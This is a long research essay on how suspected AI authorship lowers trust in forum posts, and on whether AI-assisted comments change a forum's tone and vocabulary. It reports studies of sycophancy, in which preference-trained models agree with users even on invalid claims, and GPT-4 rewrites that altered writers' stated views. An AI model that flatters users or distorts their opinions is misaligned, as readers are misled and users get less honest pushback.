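Readers who suspect AI trust a post less mainly because of what they believe about its author. People trust AI-worded text about as much as human text, and sometimes more, when nobody mentions AI. But they often trust a post less if they think AI wrote it, even when a person wrote every word.

Researchers can isolate the effect of belief on trust by giving two groups the same text and telling them different things about who wrote it. Giving the groups different texts without saying who wrote them mostly measures the effect of wording. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that experiments on labels usually keep the real source the same, often by using only human-made items, so they cannot show the effect of AI text itself.

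### The early experiments

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied both the wording of conversations and what participants believed about their partner's use of AI. They paired 438 people to discuss a policy issue by text message for about seven minutes. Some participants, chosen at random, saw "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that services such as Gmail suggest. Nobody knew whether their partner had them. About one message in seven was a smart reply.

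People whose partners used more smart replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. After the conversation, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked participants how often they thought their partner had used them. The more smart replies people suspected, the less cooperative and likeable they found their partner. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use.

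Random assignment supports the finding that the wording helped, but not the finding that suspicion did harm. People may have judged a partner to be both unfriendly and automated because the partner seemed curt or odd.

In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by humans, and asked how much they trusted each host. In one experiment, the researchers led some of the 389 participants to believe that the hosts had written their own profiles, and the rest to believe that an AI system had written all of them. Both groups gave an average trust score of 66.6 out of 100. In another experiment, the researchers told 197 participants that AI had written some of the profiles. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect,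 after the androids in *Blade Runner*. It appeared only when people believed they were looking at a mix of human and AI writing, which most online communities now contain.

A third experiment, with 208 participants, better shows the size of the effect. The researchers took profiles that people in a pretest had found AI-like and labelled them as AI-generated. Compared with a group who thought that hosts had written everything, the labels lowered trust in these profiles by about 4.4 points relative to the human-like ones. Another group saw no labels but had to guess who wrote each profile. They trusted the profiles they considered "definitely AI-generated" 16.6 points less than those they considered "definitely human-written". The gap is much larger for guesses than for labels, probably because people who dislike a profile are quicker to decide that a machine wrote it.

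Suspicion of AI and dislike of the writing are also hard to separate in book reviews. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% raised the possibility of AI authorship. Complaints about shallow content were much more common in these reviews than in other critical reviews. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. For books about generative AI, the figure was 35%. Some of those books may well contain more AI text, but their readers also already have AI in mind.

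### What happens when nobody mentions AI

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote another version based on the person's paragraph, their bullet points or only their rating of how much they agreed. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time.

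Other people then read the paragraphs without hearing anything about AI. In one study, 802 readers each had 20p of real money and could send any part of it to a paragraph's author. The author would receive three times that sum and could return some of it, so sending more showed more trust. Readers sent 1.56p more to authors of AI-assisted paragraphs than to authors of unassisted ones. The difference was 0.58p where AI had barely changed the impression the writer made, and 2.49p where it had changed that impression a lot.

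Readers thus put more trust in the people whom AI had misrepresented most, perhaps because the AI versions made writers seem more confident, better informed and better educated. The readers knew nothing else about the writers and came across each of them only once, whereas regulars on a forum can compare a post with what its author usually writes.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in how trustworthy readers rated original and AI-altered posts. The researchers took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models refine them with four prompts. Each of 214 participants rated one original and three altered posts. The altered posts scored 0.016 higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.11.

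The results may differ because the models in this experiment mostly polished finished posts, while Röttger and colleagues' models sometimes wrote a whole paragraph from a single number. Even in this experiment, though, one prompt told the model to add an idea that was not in the original. Readers, who had no way of knowing this, trusted those posts 0.23 points more than posts the model was simply asked to refine.

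Participants then judged whether a human had written each post without AI. They suspected AI in 43% of the altered posts and 22% of the originals, so they were about twice as likely to suspect a post that AI had altered. Joos and colleagues describe this performance as close to chance because only 49% of all judgments were correct, but that figure counts "don't know" as incorrect and combines the altered posts with the originals.

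### What labels do

Experiments that tell readers whether AI wrote a text give the cleanest evidence of how that belief affects trust, because readers don't have to guess. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026), a preregistered study at Macquarie University, 547 people each read either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT praised remote working. They were then told that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to refine it, or that AI had written it without JT's oversight. The wording of each text was the same whatever they were told. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The authenticity ratings covered, for instance, whether JT seemed to stand by their beliefs.

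| Supposed author | Trust in JT, email | Trust in JT, social post | Authenticity, email | Authenticity, social post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| JT with AI help | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| AI alone | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

When AI had supposedly written the whole text, trust in both the email and the social post fell by about 1.4 points. AI help made no clear difference to trust in the email but lowered trust in the social post by 0.8 points. Perhaps people see emails as a way to convey information and social media posts as a way to express oneself. AI help also made no clear difference to how likely readers were to use the information, so they may judge the writer more harshly than the content.

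Attentiveness varied across the three groups. After reading, 4% of people in the human group misidentified the author, compared with 18% in the AI-assisted group and 22% in the AI group. The researchers excluded these people, but found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with everyone included.

Participants rated disclosing AI use as important, at 5.4 out of 7. They expected that a disclosure would hardly affect their view of a text, yet people who read about JT's AI use thought less of JT. Sahebi and colleagues call this conflict between wanting disclosure and penalising it the disclosure paradox. Members who admit to using AI are penalised at once, whereas those who keep quiet are penalised only if someone finds out. *Perceived Trust and Transparency* suggests that most of those who keep quiet would not be found out.

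Other experiments also found that labels can do harm, but their results differ on how often. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026) reports two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, in which people viewed Instagram profiles with images labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Both AI labels reduced people's liking for the content and their willingness to engage with it, especially when the content was emotional. Revealing the AI's role late rather than early made people less negative about AI-enhanced content, but made no difference for fully AI-generated content.

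By contrast, Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, found that people judged news articles and social media posts about equally credible whether the label named a human or an AI author. Human posts on social media had only a slight advantage. Earlier research reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) also found that plain labels identifying content as AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it.

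These results are easier to reconcile if suspecting AI lowers trust mainly when readers expect a person behind the text. People seem to mind AI more when a post claims to express someone's feelings or convictions than when it reports facts. Differences between the studies' samples, labels and questions probably also explain some of the disagreement.

A label can even increase trust in a bot that does not pretend to be a person. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 students at a high school in Henan, China. All the students saw replies from AI bots and news posts with AI-generated images, with either no labels, simple labels or more detailed ones. Simple labels increased students' trust in the bots by 0.65 and their willingness to interact with them by 0.84 on the questionnaire's rating scales. For news images, simple labels reduced trust.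 The detailed label, which warned students to "carefully discern", reduced their intention to share the news by 0.53.

Only 54 students gave usable questionnaires, or about 18 per group. A comparison that small can reliably detect only very large effects, of nearly one standard deviation, so the significant effects are probably overestimates. The students may also have been unusually receptive to AI. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of the Chinese public trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

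A planned trial on Zhihu could test AI labels on a real platform. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026), registered in January 2026, would assign 1,000 users to five groups. One group would see human answers and another AI answers, both without labels. The other three would see answers labelled as AI-generated, as AI-generated and revised by a person, or as AI-generated with references. Comparing the two unlabelled groups would show the effect of the text, and comparing labelled with unlabelled AI answers would show the effect of believing that AI wrote them. The registry lists the trial as in development, with no results. With 200 users per group, the trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.28 standard deviations, so it might miss the smaller effect of 0.2 that the plan mentions.

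Labelling some posts as AI also affects how people read the others. According to the research reviewed in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), labels can reduce belief in true claims that come with AI content and increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. If a forum asks members to label AI posts and only the honest ones comply, readers may assume that a person wrote every unlabelled post.

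### Why unlabelled AI comments still get votes

The AI comments that La Cava and colleagues found on Reddit usually did about as well in the voting as human ones. The comments carried no labels, so this is what one would expect if readers trust a post less mainly because they believe AI wrote it. Readers who do not think about who wrote a comment, as seems to have been the case in the Zurich experiment, have no reason to mark it down.

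In the LinkedIn experiment, 64% of participants said they had judged posts partly by whether they sounded like AI. These participants tended to rate the altered posts lower than the human ones, though the correlation was weak (−0.18), and those who said they hadn't rated the altered posts slightly higher. These opposite tendencies would partly cancel out in an average, and could do the same in a vote count.

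Votes are also a poor measure of trust. A reader can upvote a useful list of tips without caring where it came from, and a suspicious reader may leave without voting. La Cava and colleagues' data end in December 2024, so they cannot show whether readers have become more wary since. Members who know AI tools are in use, like those in Møller and colleagues' groups, may grow suspicious whatever the text looks like.

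### What effort used to prove

Readers seem to distrust posts they suspect are AI-written partly because they care about the writer's effort as well as the words. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the idea that someone has outsourced personal effort. In the Airbnb experiments, participants rarely complained that the profiles were inaccurate, but several resented hosts for using AI, and one wondered what else such a host would be lazy about.

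Economists call a signal costly when only some people are willing to spend the money or effort to send it. Four careful paragraphs about your broken router used to be such a signal, because someone who hadn't thought about the problem was unlikely to spend the time writing them. An LLM can write the same paragraphs in seconds, so readers can no longer infer from them that anyone thought about the problem.

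The best evidence that easily produced text destroys such a signal comes from a job market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people apply for coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price. The study used an LLM to measure how closely each proposal matched the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it.

Before LLMs, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as a $26 lower price, on a site where bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the applicant would finish the job. After people began using LLMs widely, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better tailored ones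 reflected less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This may exaggerate the present damage, since employers can still learn something from a proposal or ask for a call. Forum members also have less at stake than employers, and most of them are unpaid. But someone choosing whose advice to follow also has to judge a stranger by their writing.

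### When readers give up

Suppose a human post is worth 10 to a reader and an AI post 4, and that reading either costs 7 in time and attention. The reader cannot tell them apart beforehand. If AI writes a share *a* of the posts, a post is worth on average

10(1 − *a*) + 4*a* = 10 − 6*a*.

Reading is worthwhile as long as this is at least 7, so readers stop once more than half the posts are AI.

A hypothetical forum gets 60 human posts and 40 AI posts a week. The average post is worth 7.6, and people keep reading. Then the number of AI posts rises to 70. The human posts are as good as before, but AI now accounts for 54% of the total, the average value falls to about 6.8, and readers leave. People who wrote carefully because they hoped for an audience have less reason to continue. If 20 human posts disappear as a result, the AI share rises to 64% and the average falls to about 6.2.

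Winning readers back is then harder than keeping them. Moderators could have kept them by deleting 10 AI posts a week, but once the 20 human posts are gone, they must delete 30.

In real communities, the decline would be more gradual because some people enjoy reading more than others and some would write for only a few readers. The model of paid platforms in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) is more pessimistic, since no creator strictly prefers working by hand once everyone has access to AI. But that model concerns people who write for payment, whereas someone who likes explaining tomato blight to strangers gets something from the writing itself.

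The whole argument depends on AI posts being worth less than the cost of reading them. If a human post is worth *h*, an AI post *v* and reading costs *c*, readers stay until the AI share exceeds

(*h* − *c*) / (*h* − *v*).

If the value of an AI post, *v*, is 4, readers leave once more than half of posts are AI. If *v* rises to 6, that threshold rises to three quarters, and at 7 or more readers never leave, however many AI posts there are. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) gives a reason to think that some AI content is worth a lot to someone, which is that many people want material on subjects too narrow for any human to find worth covering. Someone who wants a guide to a forgotten board game may have to choose between an AI post and nothing.

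Votes could also stop the decline. Suppose that in the forum with 60 human and 70 AI posts, 60% of the human posts and 30% of the AI posts get enough votes to reach the top of the page. Someone who reads only those sees 36 human posts and 21 AI posts, worth 7.8 on average, and has a reason to stay. But some people have to read the unsorted posts first, at a small loss, and voters have to prefer the human posts. The Reddit votes show little sign of this preference. Either voters cannot tell which comments took thought, so votes will not protect the community, or the AI comments are about as useful as the human ones, so the community needs less protection. We cannot tell which is true from the vote counts alone.

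Reputation does not depend on how much work went into a particular post. *How online misinformation works* (2025) explains that a signal can stay reliable if faking it has bad consequences, even if producing it takes no effort. Its example is male sparrows, whose plumage signals their fighting ability. The feathers take little effort to grow, but a weak bird with a strong bird's plumage risks being attacked. Similarly, a regular who posts careless AI advice can lose a reputation built over years.

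Readers can't use reputation to judge newcomers, who have none. If readers protect themselves by reading only familiar names, new members get no answers and no audience, and the community slowly ages. Reputation may also be a weaker guide to ability than readers hope. On Freelancer.com, applicants' visible records, including their ratings, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated. Readers of a small forum are better off, because they have seen many of a regular's posts and can remember whether the advice worked.

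Readers can also try to judge each post for themselves. In the model in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), high-quality content survives only if audiences can still tell it from the rest and writers still have a reason to make the effort. The readers in Joos and colleagues' experiment had some ability to tell posts apart, and even a little would help. If people on the forum suspect posts at the rates found on LinkedIn and skip the ones they suspect, they avoid 30 of the 70 AI posts. The posts they still read are worth 7.2 on average, just enough to keep them on the forum. They also wrongly skip 13 of the 60 human posts.

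### Who gets accused

Readers often suspect the wrong people because their clues are poor. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether dating, job and host profiles were written by a human or AI. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each guess whether they were right barely helped.

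People took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although humans had written most of the profiles with these features. They were also slightly more likely to suspect profiles with grammatical mistakes, which AI was less likely to have written. They were right to suspect repetition and nonsense, which were more common in AI text. The AI models were older than ChatGPT, so today's clues will differ. Dibia cites research showing that people who use LLMs for writing every day recognise AI text much more accurately, but a forum member who accuses someone of using AI may not have that experience.

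As with detectors, how many accusations are wrong depends heavily on how much AI text there is. In the LinkedIn experiment, readers suspected 43% of AI-altered posts and 22% of human ones. The table applies those rates to Pangram's 2026 estimates of AI text.

| Where | AI texts per 1,000 | AI texts suspected | Human texts suspected | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit replies | about 20 | 9 | 220 | 96% |
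| Reddit posts | 116 | 50 | 198 | 80% |
| LinkedIn posts over 250 words | 410 | 176 | 132 | 43% |

These numbers are only a rough guide because the participants were answering a direct question about authorship, which ordinary readers seldom ask themselves, and because fully AI-generated posts may be easier to spot than human posts that AI has polished. Still, where AI text is rare, most of the posts that readers suspect will be written by people unless readers become far more accurate. A Reddit member who replies "this is AI" to every polished comment is probably wrong most of the time.

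Members who write formally are at particular risk because long words and unusual phrases make readers suspect AI. If people write in a second language without AI, their mistakes may make them seem less competent or, by the clues people used in 2022, slightly more like a machine. If they use AI, readers are much more likely to take them for native speakers (the odds were about four times higher in Röttger and colleagues' experiment). AI can therefore remove a disadvantage, but only as long as nobody notices or asks about it. A disclosure such as "I used AI to fix my English" may bring back some of the distrust they had avoided, though readers might forgive this use more readily than others. Detectors, which are biased against second-language writing, can add to the distrust.

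There is little direct evidence on how often forum members face false accusations, but discussions among students suggest that the experience is upsetting. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) found 108 Reddit posts by students who said they had been falsely accused of cheating with AI. About 90% of the posts were negative, and they drew 4,893 comments, an average of 45 each. Posts by students who admitted cheating and getting caught averaged about four. We can't tell from these counts how many of the accused students were innocent. Similar worries appear outside education in threads collected in *RealityTest* (2026), where people ask how to spot AI accounts on Reddit and discuss call-centre workers who are tired of callers mistaking them for AI.

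Forum members accused of using AI have few ways to prove to strangers that they wrote a post themselves, whereas students can at least show a teacher earlier drafts. An accusation can also shift the discussion from the post's advice to its author. Long-standing members can point to posts they wrote before ChatGPT existed, and anyone can answer a detailed follow-up question, although an AI could help with that too. Newcomers have no such history and are the most likely to give up on the community after one accusation.

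## Does AI make the tone kinder, or more uniform?

Comments people write with an LLM tend to be warmer and less hostile than those they write alone, but they also tend to contain less disagreement and personal experience. The evidence that AI makes a whole community sound alike is weaker, because AI also makes comments longer, and longer texts score as more similar on the usual measures.

### Where the politeness comes from

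An LLM first learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, much of it rude. Developers then train it on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, a second model learns from their choices to score replies, and the developers adjust the LLM to write replies that score higher. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the LLM learns to agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

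Raters slightly prefer agreeable replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored the replies in three collections of comparisons between replies. Among crowdworkers choosing the more helpful reply, the winner was more agreeable than the loser 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries. Often the more agreeable reply agreed with someone who was right. But when people made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points.

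*Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds that most sets of human ratings favour polite answers, though general votes from chatbot arenas do not. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that preferred replies are slightly more positive in tone, but that politeness alone has little influence on preference.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In a common version, the LLM maximises its reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If one kind of reply earns *d* more reward than another, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of producing it by

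e^(*d*/*β*),

where *β* sets the size of the penalty. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, the crowdworkers chose it 59% of the time, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. With an invented *β* of 0.1, the odds rise about 35-fold, so an LLM that used to agree half the time would agree 97% of the time. Real training is messier, because replies differ in many ways and developers try to correct for sycophancy.

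Something like this may explain why LLMs overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama model before and after this kind of training. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then showed people pairs of research summaries that differed mainly in how many of the overused words they contained, and people preferred the summary with more of them 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward chose pairs that differed a lot, so the preference is probably even weaker in ordinary text.

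Developers also use LLMs to judge replies during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. Compared with a model whose judges played those values down, it was about 3 percentage points more likely to endorse claims it should have questioned. Giving finished models a profile of their user had a larger effect, about 7 points across 14 models. A forum member whose assistant knows their opinions may therefore get less pushback on a draft before posting it.

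### Warmer comments on Reddit

La Cava and colleagues, who searched 51 subreddits for AI text, also compared the social signals in AI and human comments. They looked at six:

| Signal | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | exchanging ideas or information |
| Status | expressing appreciation, gratitude or admiration |
| Support | giving emotional or practical help |
| Fun | leisure, laughter and joy |
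| Conflict | contrasting or diverging views |
| Similarity | shared interests, motivations or outlooks |

A separate classifier for each signal, trained on Reddit comments, scores every sentence from 0 to 1. A comment gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and it conveys the signal if that score reaches the 85th percentile. Long comments have more chances to contain a high-scoring sentence, so La Cava and colleagues then adjust for length. A comment that conveys the signal counts as 1 if it is of average length, 0.5 if it is one standard deviation longer, and 1.5 if it is one standard deviation shorter.

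| Type of community | AI comments scored higher on | Human comments scored higher on |
|---|---|---|
| Information (r/askscience) | status, support | knowledge, similarity |
| Social support (r/relationship_advice) | status, support | knowledge, similarity |
| Discussion (r/politics) | knowledge, status | support, conflict, similarity |
| Identity (r/teenagers) | status | knowledge, fun, conflict, similarity |
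| Chit-chat (r/CasualConversation) | status, support | knowledge, similarity |

AI comments scored higher on status everywhere. La Cava and colleagues attribute this partly to AI's authoritative style, but they define status as admiration for someone else, so flattery seems a better explanation. Human comments scored higher on similarity everywhere, perhaps because people can say that the same thing happened to them.

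The scoring makes some of these differences more convincing than others. Among comments that pass the cut-off, the final score depends only on length, so a mildly grateful comment scores the same as a very grateful one of equal length. The adjustment also lowers the scores of long comments, and AI comments were longer in every type of community (419 words against 253 in the discussion groups). This may explain part of the human lead in knowledge, fun and similarity, but it makes the AI lead in status more credible, since AI comments scored higher despite the adjustment.

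The comparison also covers only long comments that the detector confidently flagged, so it mainly describes AI text that people posted with little or no editing.

### When people can change the wording

In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, first released in November 2024, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025) asked about 100 people in India and the United States to reply constructively to hostile Reddit threads about Islam or homosexuality. Half wrote alone. The others drafted a comment, had GPT-4 rewrite it using either a suggested instruction such as "Use polite and respectful tone" or one of their own, and could then edit the result.

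People accepted 62% of the rewrites, rejected 13%, asked for another version of 11% and edited 9%. Among the 87 people who used the AI's text, the average sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.12 in the first draft to 0.67 in the final comment. The average toxicity score fell from 0.18 to 0.08.

The few people who edited an AI rewrite made it less cheerful. Average sentiment fell from 0.78 to 0.21, not far above that of a typical first draft, and toxicity rose very slightly, from 0.08 to 0.11. These figures come from only about ten comments, but they suggest that AI's default tone is more cheerful than some people want to sound. Most participants posted the more cheerful version anyway. They may have liked it, or not cared enough to change a comment they were being paid to write.

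Some participants complained of "HR-sounding language", and one said the AI had turned a remark about Muslims being "hardcore" into "deep-seated religious commitment". In 12 cases (12.7%), the rewrite also changed the person's opinion. One Indian participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and the AI rewrote this as support for same-sex marriage. The AI was most likely to distort mixed views like this one.

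In 64% of comparisons, other people judged a co-written comment more constructive than one that someone had written alone. But GPT-4 and people disagreed somewhat about what makes a comment constructive. When one comment argued for a position and another weighed both sides, GPT-4 chose the balanced one 84% of the time, while people chose it 68% of the time. GPT-4 cited politeness and balance more often, and people put more weight on logic and facts. An assistant that applies GPT-4's criteria may therefore remove some of the argument that readers want.

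The tone also depends on the AI's instructions. One participant told the AI to make the other side "sound dumb for being so bigoted". Dislikes went up in Møller and colleagues' experiment, where most of the tools had instructions to be direct and informal.

### Where AI's vocabulary spread

A kinder tone can come with a narrower vocabulary. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) tracked 56 words that LLMs overuse, including "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers posted on 170 Stack Exchange sites from January 2019 to March 2024. Liu left out Stack Overflow, which is part of the same network, because it is so large that it would have dominated the data.

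From the second quarter of 2023, the 56 words appeared about 14% more often than their earlier trend predicted. Liu compared this with 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common, and none rose by more than 7%. Before ChatGPT, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the 56 words, so a 14% rise means only about 8 more answers in every 1,000.

The rise varied across sites. Of the 15 site characteristics Liu compared, the best predictor of the rise was the share of answers edited within 30 days of posting, measured before ChatGPT. Use of the words rose by about 29% relative to comparable words on the third of sites with the least editing, but did not rise on the third with the most. The sites with the largest increases were mostly small forums about products and technology, such as those for the shop software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero. There was no change on Skeptics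 and Role-playing Games, where people edited more than half of the answers.

The pattern does not seem to come from editors deleting words typical of AI, because it also appears among answers that nobody edited. It is linked to how often people revise their own answers, not how often others correct them. People who revise their answers may have less use for AI, or short technical questions may suit AI better. Liu had no data on who used AI and found the link with editing only after examining many characteristics, but the link held when the sites were randomly split in half.

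People who share a vocabulary are not necessarily making the same points, and measures of similarity can mislead. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws its author's earlier claim that ChatGPT narrowed conservative speech more than progressive speech. A measure that does not vary with comment length showed no such narrowing in six million comments. Liu reports a similar problem on technical Stack Exchange sites, where answers seemed to converge after ChatGPT's release because they had grown longer.

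### Do people make the same points?

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment to test more directly whether AI reduces the variety of ideas in a group. It had 247 people write two short essays each, with no AI, one AI assistant or two assistants with different roles. The assistants gave brief feedback as people wrote. Another LLM extracted the key points from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar the points were across writers.

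Essays written with one assistant scored 0.33 points higher for quality on a five-point scale than essays written without AI, but the similarity of the points they made rose from 0.735 to 0.748. With two assistants, quality improved by 0.23 and similarity was 0.737, about the same as without AI. Using two assistants looks promising, but the difference in similarity between one assistant and two could be chance (*p* = 0.065), and people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. The loss of variety with one assistant was also small.

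AI can steer people towards particular subjects even when they type every word themselves. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who saw AI suggestions about a topic had 65% higher odds of writing about it in their own text. In experiments with AI summaries, comments also drifted towards the summary. If everyone in a thread sees suggestions from the same model, they may all make the same argument.

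How much people rely on AI also seems to matter. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to an LLM. About half of those 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the group without AI. The rest had it write much of the text, and their essays were similar to one another, contained half as many pronouns and were 68.9% more likely to take no side. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied as everyone else. People chose how much to use the AI, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

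The researchers' other test avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, which the students had revised themselves, and gave the original drafts to three LLMs with an expert's comments. The students' revisions changed the essays in many directions, while the LLMs' revisions mostly changed them in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the LLMs cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. They also used more emotional words, both positive and negative, so AI editing does not simply make a text calmer.

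This helps explain an apparent conflict with Shahid and colleagues, who found that when people on the same side of a thread co-wrote comments with AI, the comments were no more alike in meaning than those people wrote alone. If every text moves the same distance in the same direction, the differences between the texts stay the same. A forum can then take on AI's tone while its members still make different points. They are more likely to lose that variety when AI also supplies the points, as it did for the heavy users.

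### AI's words in human speech

People may also pick up AI's wording and use it without AI's help. Posts are poor evidence of this because members may have pasted AI text, so researchers have turned to unscripted speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended with newer data. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how its use would have changed without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words that had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

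In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above the estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. "Delve" later fell to 15% below the estimate, around the time it became known as a sign of AI and newer models stopped favouring it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. People may therefore drop a word when they notice that it makes them sound like a chatbot, but few people notice most of these words.

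The researchers' experiment suggests that AI could make language more uniform because people pick up a chatbot's words. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

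Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in a smaller set of podcasts, and no clear change in those words' synonyms. They leave open whether AI caused the rise. Their results also suggest that the growth on Stack Exchange came largely from AI-written text. "Crucial" became about 25% less common in the podcasts but nearly twice as common on the least edited Stack Exchange sites. If people were mainly adopting AI's words as their own, "crucial" would probably have become more common in both. The comparison is imperfect, though, because podcast guests and people answering questions about Magento are different groups, and the recordings run to 2025, a year later than the answers.

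None of this shows that people who never use AI pick up its wording from those who do. The podcasters may use chatbots, and everyone in the experiment had just talked to one. News articles in many languages now contain more AI-associated words, according to *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), but journalists may have written some of those articles with AI. A direct test would have people read a forum full of AI comments and then write their own comments without AI.

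### Better manners, or less to disagree with

A fall in a forum's average toxicity score can mean that members have learned to disagree without insults, or that they disagree less. Imagine a thread with 40 civil comments that score 0.1 each and 10 rude objections that score 0.7 each, for an average of 0.22. If AI rewrites the rude objections as civil ones that score 0.1, the average falls to 0.1. If it turns them into friendly agreement with the same score, the average also falls to 0.1, but the thread has lost ten objections. Either change could explain a fall in toxicity, including the one in r/politics after ChatGPT's release.

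The co-writing experiment mostly supports the first reading. Participants wrote down their thoughts before the AI rewrote them, and most were happy with the result. The AI can help an angry person make a point without abuse before they have calmed down, which benefits both them and the people they are answering. But one rewrite in eight contained a misstatement, which is a lot for a forum about religion or politics, where people with mixed views may be the most useful to hear from.

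"More uniform" fits better than "kinder" when people let AI write most of a comment. Essays written mostly by AI were more often neutral and less personal, and AI comments on Reddit scored lower on conflict than human ones in political and identity groups. There is less evidence about humour. Human comments scored clearly higher on fun only in the identity groups, and the adjustment for length may account for some of that difference.

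How much this matters depends on why people visit. A newcomer with a software problem may welcome a courteous answer and not miss the sarcasm. On r/changemyview, a comment that politely accepts the poster's opinion fails at the subreddit's main purpose, which is to challenge that opinion. In a support group, AI can offer kind words, but it can't speak from the experience of having lost a parent.

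## Did political discussion on Reddit become less polarised after ChatGPT?

Comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, became slightly less hostile in the three months after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) reports this change and finds that liberals and conservatives also moved further apart in the positions they expressed. The fall in hostility seems real, though ChatGPT may not have caused it. The growing gap in positions is probably a by-product of how the researchers classified people as liberal or conservative.

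### How the researchers scored the comments

The data consist of 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 people. They cover September 2022 to the end of February 2023, with ChatGPT's release on 30 November in the middle, and the same months a year earlier. This difference-in-differences design uses the earlier year as the control instead of other communities, which should remove changes that happen every winter. The sample includes only people who had commented at least once between 1 June and 1 December 2021, so that newcomers could not drive the result.

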